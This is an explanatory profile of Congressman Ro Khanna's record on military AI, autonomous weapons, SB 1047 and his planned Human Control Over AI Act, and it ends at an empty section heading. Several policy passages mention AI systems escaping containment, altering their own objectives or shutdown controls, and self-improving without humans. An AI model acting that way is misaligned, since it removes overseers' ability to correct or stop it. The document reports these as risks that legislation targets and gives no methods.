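# Ro Khanna on AI, Military Technology and Silicon Valley

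## Who is Ro Khanna, and what power does he have over AI policy?

Rohit "Ro" Khanna (born 1976) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented California's 17th congressional district, in Silicon Valley, since January 2017. He is the senior Democrat on the cyber and AI subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon and writes the House version of the yearly defense policy bill. Since January 2026 he has also been the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, created in 2023 to study America's strategic rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party.

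Republicans have held the House since 2023, so in both posts Khanna is a "ranking member", the senior member of the minority party on a committee. A ranking member has a staff and a platform but does not set the agenda. Democrats won the House back in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when his appointment to the China post also ends.

### District and career

The district takes in Sunnyvale, Cupertino, Santa Clara, Milpitas and Newark, with parts of Fremont and San Jose. It has about 756,000 residents and a median household income of about $187,000. Apple and Intel have their headquarters there. Richard Morgan's profile for Fortune, *Meet Ro Khanna, Silicon Valley's Man in the Middle* (2018), adds Google, Oracle and Tesla to the list, but Google's head office is next door, in Mountain View. The seat is safely Democratic, and Kamala Harris carried it by 38 points in 2024.

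Khanna studied economics at the University of Chicago and law at Yale, then practiced intellectual property law. In 2009 President Obama made him a deputy assistant secretary at the Commerce Department, where he led trade missions and worked to increase exports. He left in 2011 for Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, a Silicon Valley law firm. He also taught economics at Stanford and law at Santa Clara University, according to the Computer History Museum's *Ro Khanna* biography. He is not an engineer, and Morgan notes that he can't code.

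Khanna first ran for Congress in 2004 as an opponent of the Iraq war, and lost the primary badly. In 2014 he challenged Mike Honda, the Democrat who held the 17th district, with money from some of the best-known people in the tech industry, including Marissa Mayer of Yahoo, Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, Eric Schmidt of Google and the investor Marc Andreessen. Honda won by three and a half points. Khanna ran again in 2016, this time refusing donations from corporations and political action committees but accepting them from individual executives and investors, and won with 61% of the vote.

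That history made Khanna easy to criticize. Scott Galloway, who wrote a book about Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google, told Morgan that Khanna's district was "the seat we give to this lobby we call Big Tech". Galloway complained that Khanna criticized AT&T's purchase of Time Warner when he should have wanted to break up the four tech companies. The complaint had some merit, since Khanna called breaking up companies "the nuclear option". But Khanna also helped found the Congressional Antitrust Caucus and attacked Amazon's takeover of Whole Foods. He was already wary of Facebook's ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp, and he wanted a tougher Federal Trade Commission before the agency opened its investigation of Facebook.

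The attacks on Khanna have since come from Silicon Valley. Bloomberg Government's *Silicon Valley's Congressman Is Taking on AI, Hawking Wealth Tax* (2026) places the day the Valley "turned against him" in late December 2025, during the dispute over a tax on billionaires.

### His technology record before 2023

Khanna was talking about AI well before ChatGPT. In 2018 he belonged to the House's Artificial Intelligence Caucus, and Morgan reported that he wanted to avoid a "Sputnik moment" in the race to develop AI. In 1957 the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit, and Americans discovered that they were behind. "Sputnik moment" is Morgan's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence for exactly what Khanna was predicting. His quoted words were about ownership. "Imagine a world where Apple, Google, and Intel were Chinese companies," he said. "It would be scary."

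In those years he put most of his energy into other causes, mainly an "Internet Bill of Rights" for users and spreading technology work beyond the coasts. He toured Kentucky, Ohio, Michigan and other states to argue for spreading that work. He also suggested taxing corporations for the jobs they displace, years before chatbots made the idea topical. His books reflect the same interests. *Entrepreneurial Nation* (2012) argues that manufacturing is still the key to America's future, and *Dignity in a Digital Age* (2022) argues that digital jobs should go to the places that have missed out on them.

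His main piece of technology legislation from this period was the Endless Frontier Act, which proposed increasing federal spending on research in AI and other fields through the National Science Foundation. According to his office, he reintroduced it in April 2021 with the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and two Republicans, Senator Todd Young and Representative Mike Gallagher. Congress heavily revised the bill, and parts of it ended up in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which also set aside $53 billion for making and researching semiconductors in the United States. Khanna can fairly claim to have co-sponsored a predecessor of that law, but not to have written the law itself.

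### Committee posts

Khanna has served on the Armed Services Committee throughout his time in Congress, but he did not start on a subcommittee that handles AI. The 2018 edition of his office's *Committees and Caucuses* lists him on the subcommittees for Readiness (training, maintenance, bases) and Strategic Forces (nuclear weapons and missile defense). His office listed the same two in 2020.

On February 2, 2023, Khanna announced that he would be ranking member of the subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation, often shortened to CITI. Official documents also use an older name, Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems. A House Armed Services Committee hearing record from the 2023–2024 Congress confirms his title. He kept it in the next Congress. *Bacon Welcomes Members to Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation*, from the Office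 of Rep. Don Bacon, lists Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, as chairman and Khanna as ranking member. Khanna gained a seat on the Seapower subcommittee at the same time, according to News India Times' *Rep. Khanna to serve on House Armed Services Subcommittee* (2025).

| Congress | Armed Services | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Readiness; Strategic Forces | Budget |
| 2019–2020 | Readiness; Strategic Forces | Budget; Oversight |
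| 2021–2022 | Member | Agriculture; Oversight (chair, Environment subcommittee) |
| 2023–2024 | CITI (ranking member) | Oversight; Select Committee on China |
| 2025–2026 | CITI (ranking member); Seapower | Oversight; Select Committee on China (ranking member from January 2026) |

Of Khanna's posts, CITI matters most for military AI. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems* page, it has jurisdiction over the Pentagon's policy, programs and accounts for artificial intelligence, along with cyber operations, most defense-wide research and the rules for buying software. When Khanna took the job, he wanted to make it easier for the Pentagon to buy commercial technology. In the Office of Rep. Ro Khanna's *Statement* (2023), he promised to look at how startups can cross the "Valley of Death", the stretch between a working prototype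 and a real military contract in which many run out of money.

Khanna's post as ranking member of the China committee is more prestigious but less powerful. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, gave it to him in January 2026, after the previous ranking member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had decided to run for the Senate. The committee investigates, holds hearings and makes recommendations, but it cannot advance legislation, as The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with 'economic patriotism' agenda to lead Democrats* explains. Its members must introduce bills individually, for other committees to consider. Khanna was an odd fit for a hawkish panel. In 2024 he was its only member to vote against the bill forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

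### What a member of the minority can do

Khanna's strongest tool is the amendment, and the best place to use it is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Congress passes an NDAA almost every year, so a provision that gets into it has a real chance of becoming law. For example, a member of the minority party might use an amendment to set limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated.

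When Armed Services meets to mark up the bill, any of its members, from either party, can offer an amendment, and a majority of the committee decides. A member can also offer an amendment on the House floor, but only if the Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, allows a vote on it. The Senate writes its own bill, and leaders of the two chambers' Armed Services committees then negotiate a single text. House amendments often disappear at this stage, because the negotiators can drop a provision, weaken it, or move it into an explanatory statement that lacks the force of law. Both chambers then vote on the negotiated text, and it goes to the president. An amendment by Khanna that the committee adopts may therefore never become law. In 2026, according to press releases from the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, the committee passed its bill in June and the House voted in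 July.

He can also question officials in public, and as ranking member he speaks right after the chairman at hearings. On May 14, 2026, CITI heard from Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering; Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer; and Owen West, who runs the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that buys from commercial technology companies. "Technology moves faster than legislation," Khanna told them in his *Ranking Member Khanna Opening Remarks* (2026), adding that even an annual conversation seemed inadequate. He concluded that Congress and the public need to be able to trust the people in those jobs. The prepared text, published by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, is courteous and rather general. He wanted to hear how Michael was using his unusually wide authority and how Stanley was ranking the many tasks in the department's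 AI strategy. Such a hearing puts answers on the record but doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything.

Writing letters takes even less effort. Khanna sent one to Secretary of State Marco Rubio in September 2026 about working with China on AI safety. In November he and the China committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to Mercedes-Benz with detailed questions about its ties to China, according to the Office of Rep. Ro Khanna. Recipients can ignore a letter signed only by a minority member, but the chairman's signature makes that harder because he can call a hearing.

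When the majority party won't hold a hearing, the minority can hold an unofficial "shadow hearing." It can't compel witnesses to appear, so it depends on voluntary ones. CyberScoop describes one on election interference that Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee held without the Republicans.

These powers are most useful for military AI. Khanna doesn't sit on Energy and Commerce or on Science, Space, and Technology, the House committees with the best claim to write rules for civilian AI. He can introduce bills on civilian AI, as he has with his AI safety bill, but the chairs of other committees decide whether they advance. Disputes over civilian AI are mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which a few large developers build. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests these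 models.

Much of the worry about AI comes from two possibilities. One is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work (Khanna uses the term for AI that exceeds human capabilities). The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI, including their own successors, so that each round speeds up the next. A much-discussed precaution is the kill switch, a technical means of shutting down or slowing an AI system on command. States have also tried to legislate. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large AI developers to take safety measures, but the governor vetoed it. As a congressman, Khanna can't vote on state bills, but he can publicly support or oppose them.

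### After the 2026 election

Khanna won re-election on November 3, 2026. He led the Republican Ritesh Tandon by about 71% to 29% when the race was called, with about 44% of the vote counted, according to Prokerala's *Outspoken critic of Trump's tariffs on India, Ro Khanna wins sixth term* (2026). Tandon had lost to him by almost the same margin in 2020 and 2022.

The Democratic majority matters more for Khanna's influence than his own election result does, because a chair picks the subjects and witnesses for hearings. Khanna chaired the Oversight Committee's environment subcommittee in 2021, when it heard from the climate activist Greta Thunberg on fossil fuel subsidies. But a ranking member does not automatically become chair when the House changes hands, and the China committee may not survive, because it is a temporary body that each new Congress has to renew. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat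 in line to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to bring the China committee's work under that committee. Khanna told National Review that keeping the China committee was important, citing its bipartisan work and the threats facing Taiwan, as the Taiwanese site Newtalk reported in *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026).

Khanna has outside support. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China in the Biden White House, and the consultant Michael Wessel argue that the standing committees each see only part of China policy. They concede to skeptics that the select committee has no jurisdiction and overlaps with others, but they would keep it and give it a new mandate that includes finding ways to cooperate with Beijing on problems such as AI. That is close to what Khanna has been asking for.

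Khanna may also run for president in 2028. Allies launched a "Run Ro" campaign in early November to draft him, but he had not declared by the end of the month. IANS's *'Run Ro' push puts Khanna under 2028 US presidential spotlight* (2026) reported that he would decide with his family after the holidays whether to run or support somebody else. On November 29 he said that a bid by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a fellow progressive, would not rule out his own, according to INDIA New England News' *Ro Khanna Leaves Door Open for 2028 Presidential Bid* (2026).

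## What has he done about military AI and defense technology?

On the Armed Services Committee, Khanna tends to win small amendments to the yearly defense bill and then vote against the bill. He lost his largest recent fight in committee, which was over technology sharing with Israel. He has firm opinions on autonomous weapons but has left it to others to legislate on them.

### Votes on the defense bill

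In May 2024 Khanna cast what he called "the lone no vote" when the committee approved the fiscal 2025 NDAA. He wanted the money to go to a modern security strategy and domestic needs "instead of further enriching defense contractors", according to *Khanna Secures Service Member Protections in NDAA Committee Markup* (2024), from his office. A year later the committee approved the fiscal 2026 bill 55–2, and the trade publication Breaking Defense named Khanna and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, as the two opponents.

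In 2026 many more Democrats turned against the bill. The committee approved the fiscal 2027 version 44–12 in June, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that every no vote came from a Democrat. The House passed it 216–212 on July 22. Khanna is not among the six Democrats listed as voting for it in the Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*. Democrats objected to the price, the war with Iran and a provision on ties with Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post.

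In March, Khanna said that Democrats should not provide "a single new dollar" for the Iran operation. In September, according to his office's press releases, he introduced the Illegal War Refund Act. It would have the government calculate what the war had cost Americans, cut the Pentagon's budget by that amount and send the money to taxpayers.

### Amendments

Khanna's office listed twelve amendments that the committee adopted in 2024. The most substantial deals with blast overpressure, the pressure wave from an explosion or a heavy weapon, which can injure the brain. The amendment would require the Pentagon to assess service members' brain function regularly throughout their careers and keep logs of their blast exposure and brain injuries. Seven others concern biotechnology, and the rest cover subjects including indoor farming on military bases and diabetes.

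His office also credited the package with protecting civilians from harm by US forces, but none of the twelve items does that. Earlier, in a July 2022 floor speech, Khanna (2022) had asked the House to let the Pentagon spend $5 million a year on tracking, reporting and responding to civilian casualties, which Congress had ordered it to do almost four years before. He pointed out that this was less than 0.01 percent of the defense budget.

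His amendments on technology are mostly modest:

| Bill | What Khanna's amendment would do | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | Set up a public-private "sandbox" to demonstrate uses of AI in biotechnology for national security | Adopted it, May 2024 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Make the Pentagon publish a biotechnology roadmap | Adopted it, May 2024 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Fund an independent study of adversaries' biotechnology | Adopted it, May 2024 |
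| Fiscal 2027 | Widen the Pentagon's reporting of AI incidents to cover worries about control | Adopted it, June 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027 | Require a report on how the Pentagon gathers workers' feedback on AI systems | Adopted it, June 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027 | Start a pilot program of automated "cloud laboratories" | Adopted it, June 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027 | Require a study of "bills of materials" in defense purchasing | Adopted it, June 2026 |
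| Fiscal 2027 | Strike the US–Israel technology initiative | Rejected it, June 2026 |

The House Armed Services Committee passed the four successful amendments from 2026 by voice vote in a single package of cyber and technology items, according to its *FY27 NDAA Committee Markup Amendment Tracker*. None of the four was law by late November, when House and Senate leaders had still not settled the final bill.

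Khanna's amendment on incident reporting is the most interesting for AI safety. The bill already included a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems. Khanna added cases where a system "operates in a manner that raises concerns regarding system control and autonomy", according to the text published by the House Armed Services Committee. The program would then cover signs that operators are losing control of an AI system, as well as more familiar failures. The wording is vague, though, and someone in the Pentagon would have to decide what counts as a concern. The amendment also covers only reporting, so it would not force anyone to switch a system off. It has a fair chance of surviving in some form, because the Senate committee's bill includes its own repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

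Khanna's clearest amendment on software buying is the study of bills of materials, which are lists of a product's components. For software, such a list helps a buyer quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects something it owns. The Pentagon would have 270 days to report on whether it could require these lists for software, hardware, AI and cryptography. The cloud laboratories are physical labs automated enough to run experiments continuously. The Pentagon would open one within a year and at least two more within three years, if Congress provided the money. The request for workers' feedback is weaker than either of these measures because it is in the report accompanying the bill, not in the bill itself.

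### New technology on a smaller budget

Khanna wants the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster, and he wants Congress to give it less money. These goals can be compatible, because the military could pay for software and drones by buying fewer ships and planes. His 2024 statement about a "modern national security strategy" suggests he favors this approach. His own technology amendments also cost little, since in most of them he asks for a report, a plan or a pilot program.

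But none of the amendments in the table takes money from an older weapon to pay for a newer one, so they give little idea of what he would cut. They also don't directly help defense start-ups, which he promised in 2023 to look at. If the Pentagon started requiring bills of materials, small suppliers might have more paperwork.

Voting against a bill that contains his own amendments also means relying on colleagues to pass it. That was safe when the committee vote was 55–2, but less safe in July 2026, when the margin on the House floor was four votes. But the NDAA only authorizes spending, and Congress appropriates the money in separate legislation, so a vote against it is more a protest against the size of the budget than a way to reduce it.

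### The US–Israel technology initiative

Khanna's biggest fight of 2026 in the committee was over Section 224 of the fiscal 2027 bill, the "United States–Israel Defense Technology Cooperation Initiative". The section would require the defense secretary to name an "executive agent", an official who would coordinate joint research, testing and production with Israel. Common Dreams' *Khanna Vows Amendment to Kill 'Insidious' Effort to Deepen Military Ties* quotes a critic who lists the fields covered, including AI, quantum technology, autonomous systems, directed-energy weapons, cyber and biotechnology. Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, and Don Davis, a North Carolina Democrat, wrote Section 224.

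Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, attacked the section first and promised an amendment on the House floor. On May 31 Khanna said he would try to remove it in committee. His *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026) consists of a single instruction to strike it.

The argument in committee on June 4 was partly about aid. An agreement signed in 2016 gives Israel $38 billion in American military aid over ten years and expires in 2028. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had written that week to Marlin Stutzman, an Indiana Republican, that he wanted to replace the aid gradually with joint development and production. Khanna told the committee that Netanyahu was trying to avoid a vote in Congress on the aid and "just wants it fused in the bill". He argued that the whole Congress should vote on whether to give Israel aid or sell it weapons, Common Dreams reported.

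Jackson and Davis replied that they had never received a letter from Netanyahu, and Jackson called the suggestion "complete misinformation". They had a point about the drafting, because Netanyahu wrote to Stutzman about a separate resolution, several days after the text of Section 224 became public. The letter shows that he liked the idea, which he has also described as his own plan, but not that he helped write the section.

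Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, gave the best defense of the initiative. He shared many of Khanna's criticisms of Netanyahu's government but argued that the United States benefits from the technology. He said the partnership is more developed than those with some NATO countries because Israel "has actually been having to fight". JNS's *House committee rejects anti-Israel amendment, advances defense bill* calls the provisions modest because they mainly coordinate existing programs. Supporters also argue that the change would save taxpayers money. JINSA, a pro-Israel security institute, lists the initiative among the provisions that match its recommendations.

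Khanna has since written that the section "integrates our military with Israel's". That overstates it, because the section provides for a coordinating official, not a merged command. The better objection is about oversight. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, argued in Common Dreams that aid requires a visible yearly vote, while joint production is hidden in the Pentagon's purchasing system. Joint production is also hard to undo, and Human Rights Watch (2026) compares it with the long effort to remove Turkey from the F-35 fighter program after Turkish firms had become suppliers.

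Khanna's amendment failed by voice vote, so there is no count, though dozens of other amendments that night went to a recorded vote. Jacobs was the only other member to speak for Khanna's amendment.

The list of floor amendments in House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* refers to "section 219 (previously section 224)", so the Section 219 that Khanna attacked in the autumn is the same initiative under a new number. Massie and Khanna, with three other Democrats, submitted an amendment to strike it. On June 29 the Rules Committee blocked a Massie–Khanna amendment that *Committee blocks Massie and Khanna's amendment to cut aid to Israel* (Mandt, 2026) describes as an effort to cut US funding. That may have been a separate proposal, but either way Section 219 was still in the bill the House passed in July.

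The Senate Armed Services Committee put a matching provision, Section 1217, in its bill. That makes removal difficult, because negotiators usually keep what both sides want. Sen. Van Hollen's office (2026) published a November 10 letter urging congressional leaders to drop both sections. Its signers wrote that Israel had already used a joint production agreement to keep American batteries of Iron Dome, a missile defense system, from reaching Ukraine. They also noted that the president can make new agreements with Israel under existing law, without a mandate from Congress.

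On the same day, Khanna (2026) wrote that he was pushing "every Democrat and our leadership" to strip out Section 219. On November 24 he sent the leaders of both Armed Services committees a bipartisan letter signed by 47 colleagues. He had far more support than in June, but still only about a ninth of the House. Five House Democrats still opposed the initiative on December 1, when Rep. Delia Ramirez's office published the *Ramirez, Tlaib, García, Lee, Pressley Joint Statement Opposing NDAA's U.S.-Israel Defense Technology* (2026).

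### Autonomous weapons

Khanna opposes letting AI kill anyone "without a human being in the loop", as he said on March 10, 2026, in the KQED radio interview *Anthropic-Pentagon Clash Spotlights Role of AI in War*. He wants Congress to ban autonomous killing.

This is stricter than the Pentagon's policy. Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and the phrase has never had a clear definition (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The policy may soon change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to rewrite the directive.

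Khanna led none of the main measures that Congress has considered on the subject:

- The Senate committee's defense bill would write the directive's principle into law and add details. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the system would have to keep records of how it chose targets. The text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.
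- The House version is thinner. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves most of the substance to the department. The amendment on preserving human commanders' responsibility for the use of force was Jacobs's.
- The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, introduced on July 17, 2026, came from Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Jacobs, as Rep. Sara Jacobs's office's *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) announced.
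- In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Beyer and Ken Buck proposed banning AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Senate committee's 2026 bill includes such a ban. Khanna did join Dina Titus of Nevada on a nuclear amendment in 2026, but it asks for a report on the consequences of resuming explosive tests and has nothing to do with AI.

The Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill is closest to what Khanna has asked for. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. The bill exempts missile defense, where a person may be too slow to react. Khanna's rule could allow the same exemption, since he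 speaks of killing people, not shooting down missiles. But "oversight" is looser than a human in the loop, because a supervisor can watch a weapon without approving each shot.

In the KQED interview, Khanna cited the deaths of girls at an Iranian school, which he said had happened even with people involved in the decision, and concluded that safeguards should be stronger. His rule requiring a human in the loop would not be enough on its own, because a person could hastily approve a bad target and still comply. The Beyer bill addresses that problem more directly by requiring targets to be checked against an independent source.

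### The Anthropic dispute and war with AI

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused to remove its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued on March 9.

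Khanna sided with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had visited Khanna's office a week before announcing the company's position. When KQED's host asked whether a private company should be able to dictate how the Pentagon uses its technology, Khanna said yes, because companies should be able to insist on basic safety standards. He said Congress should ultimately set those standards and prohibit autonomous killing and domestic mass surveillance. Until then, he thought, technology leaders had to set the ethical limits.

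The objection behind the host's question is serious, because voters can't remove a chief executive and a company that can veto a lawful military operation could do so for bad reasons as well as good ones. Khanna's answer is reasonable as a stopgap, but it depends on Congress acting. A single company's refusal also achieves little if a competitor accepts the work, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon during the dispute. Khanna had a chance to propose the two bans in committee in June, but none of the amendments in the table would have imposed either, and the only one he brought to a separate vote concerned Israel.

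His language about AI and war became more dramatic over the year. "Winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war," he said on CBS's *Face the Nation* on September 20, according to KYMA's *California congressman on potential AI misuse and AI Force* (2026). "It is catastrophic for civilization." He was explaining why he had written to Chinese AI companies, none of which had replied, and why he wanted an agreement with Xi Jinping modeled on arms control. The interview also covered President Trump's plan to form an "AI Force".

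## What safety rules does he want for advanced AI, at home and with China?

In August 2024, Khanna urged California's governor to veto an AI safety bill. Two years later, he wants a federal agency that would license advanced models, a temporary ban on self-improving AI, and a treaty with China that would extend similar limits worldwide.

### From SB 1047 to "extinction risk"

The California bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), it would have required developers to publish how they prevent large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down. It would also have made them liable for catastrophes.

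Khanna opposed SB 1047 in a statement on August 13, 2024, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites and Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduces. He agreed that AI needed legislation, but he called this bill "ineffective, punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses" and a threat to California's spirit of innovation. He wanted lawmakers to start with labels on AI-generated products, then pass stronger privacy and antitrust rules. He named misinformation, deepfakes and inequality as risks.

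Two days later he and seven other California Democrats asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In a letter led by Representative Zoe Lofgren, they described it as "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". They thought methods for measuring AI risk were still too immature to support such a law. They also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported.

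Khanna's point about small businesses was weak. Few of them spend $100 million training a model, and the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had amended it to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing one, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. A stronger argument was that the bill could hurt small businesses indirectly. A company can't control what strangers do with a model it gives away, so if it were liable, it might stop giving models away, which would hurt the small firms that build on them.

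Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Wiener complained that the industry's voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then pressed the letter's signers to lead on national safeguards such as whistleblower protections.

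By September 2025 Khanna sounded more like Wiener. Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* reports that he told a conference, "The challenge has been, actually, we have no regulation," and called for "basic safety regulations". TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement* (2025) reports that by December he also opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. This is consistent with his stand on SB 1047, since he could dislike one state's bill and still want states to be free to legislate. However, his position would also protect future state bills like SB 1047.

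In September 2026 he told CNBC that AI poses a "civilizational extinction risk". He doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he now takes seriously a danger that he and his colleagues had called hypothetical, but recent warnings from people who had worked at Anthropic or still did may have influenced him. Early that month Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, saying that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, Common Dreams reported.

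Within days, Khanna posted a five-step plan on X. It called for certification of new models, liability and criminal penalties for companies, and a new federal agency, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The bill he announced at the end of the month included most of the plan.

### The Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna gave CNBC a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act, which the network reported on September 28, 2026. The fullest account of the act's contents, Stan's *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (2026), says that Khanna "plans to introduce" it. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also says the bill has yet to be introduced. No bill number or text seems to be public, so the act is best understood as an announced plan.

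The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

The new agency would write safety rules, audit frontier models and license both their training and their deployment, with a focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Licensing training is more ambitious than licensing deployment, because regulators would have to judge a model before it exists. Independent auditors would work on site at each frontier lab and answer directly to the agency.

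The agency would also set containment standards covering sandboxes (test environments sealed off from real systems), air gaps (no network connection), kill switches, and controls to stop a model from escaping onto the internet. It would regulate the advanced chips that the labs use, too. For foreign developers, the bill calls for the administration to pursue enforceable agreements and targeted export controls.

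Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system. This is much tougher than SB 1047, from which Wiener removed the threat of perjury charges after critics said it could put developers in jail.

Khanna would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations. That clause seems unlikely to deter anyone who isn't already deterred by the prospect of mass death. The requirement for extensive liability insurance could do more, because an insurer has a reason to inspect a lab before covering it. But no insurer could pay for the extinction that Khanna is worried about, and even a smaller disaster would be hard to price if it had no precedent.

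Khanna said he based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, not on what AI executives wanted. He named Model Evaluation and Threat Research, which tests what AI systems can do; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence; and Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems escape control. He told CNBC that he wanted the bill "to give voice to the AI safety community". However, these groups are better placed to describe the danger than to say how a licensing office would work.

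### Where would self-improvement begin?

AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, so a ban on recursive self-improvement needs to specify which kinds of AI help are still allowed.

Suppose an engineer asks a model to make a training program run faster. The model rewrites the program and tests it, and the engineer approves the change. The lab then uses the faster program to train the model's successor, which is better at rewriting training programs. People have stayed in charge throughout, but AI has helped improve AI, and the next round will probably go faster.

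The part of the ban about objectives and shutdown controls doesn't apply to this case, because the model hasn't altered its own. The part about recursive self-improvement might apply, and if it does, it would stop work that every frontier lab now does daily. If it covers only systems that run the whole improvement cycle without a person, a lab could comply by having someone approve changes that nobody has time to read.

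A more workable rule might let AI write code but require people to choose the research, authorize each training run and understand what they are approving. Outsiders couldn't tell from the paperwork whether a lab was following such a rule, which is perhaps the best argument for Khanna's resident auditors. The ban would also start before the agency had written its rules, so in its first months, when it would be strictest, labs would be least sure what it covered.

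### Rival bills and the White House accord

The AI Kill Switch Act, from California Democrat Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is much narrower. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down, slow or suspend their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would cover AI companies that generate at least $500 million a year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, 2026). Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the forensic records (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). Under the bill, the government would mostly step in once a model looked dangerous, whereas Khanna wants developers to get its permission before they start training.

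Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than Khanna, whose bill would let most advanced AI development continue under license. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

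Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill's sponsors themselves say AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Khanna's domestic ban is less open to this objection because it targets a way of developing AI rather than a level of ability, though the coding example shows that the objection can still apply.

In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were drafting a bipartisan bill that Cruz said would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Gold's sources called it the only viable option before 2027. Even with a Democratic House from January, Khanna's bill would need to pass the Senate and, barring a veto override, get President Trump's signature.

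Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On September 29, the day after CNBC's report, he and a group of AI companies signed a White House accord on safety. Khanna responded that Americans can't trust tech billionaires to keep them safe or protect their jobs. In *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) replied that the accord doesn't require anyone to trust the billionaires, and credited it with promoting "competitive AI safety measures".

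Bolt's argument has since grown somewhat stronger. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. But Khanna's objection still applies to both the promises and the auditors, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise, and an auditor it hires is less independent than one who reports to a regulator.

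### Competing with China

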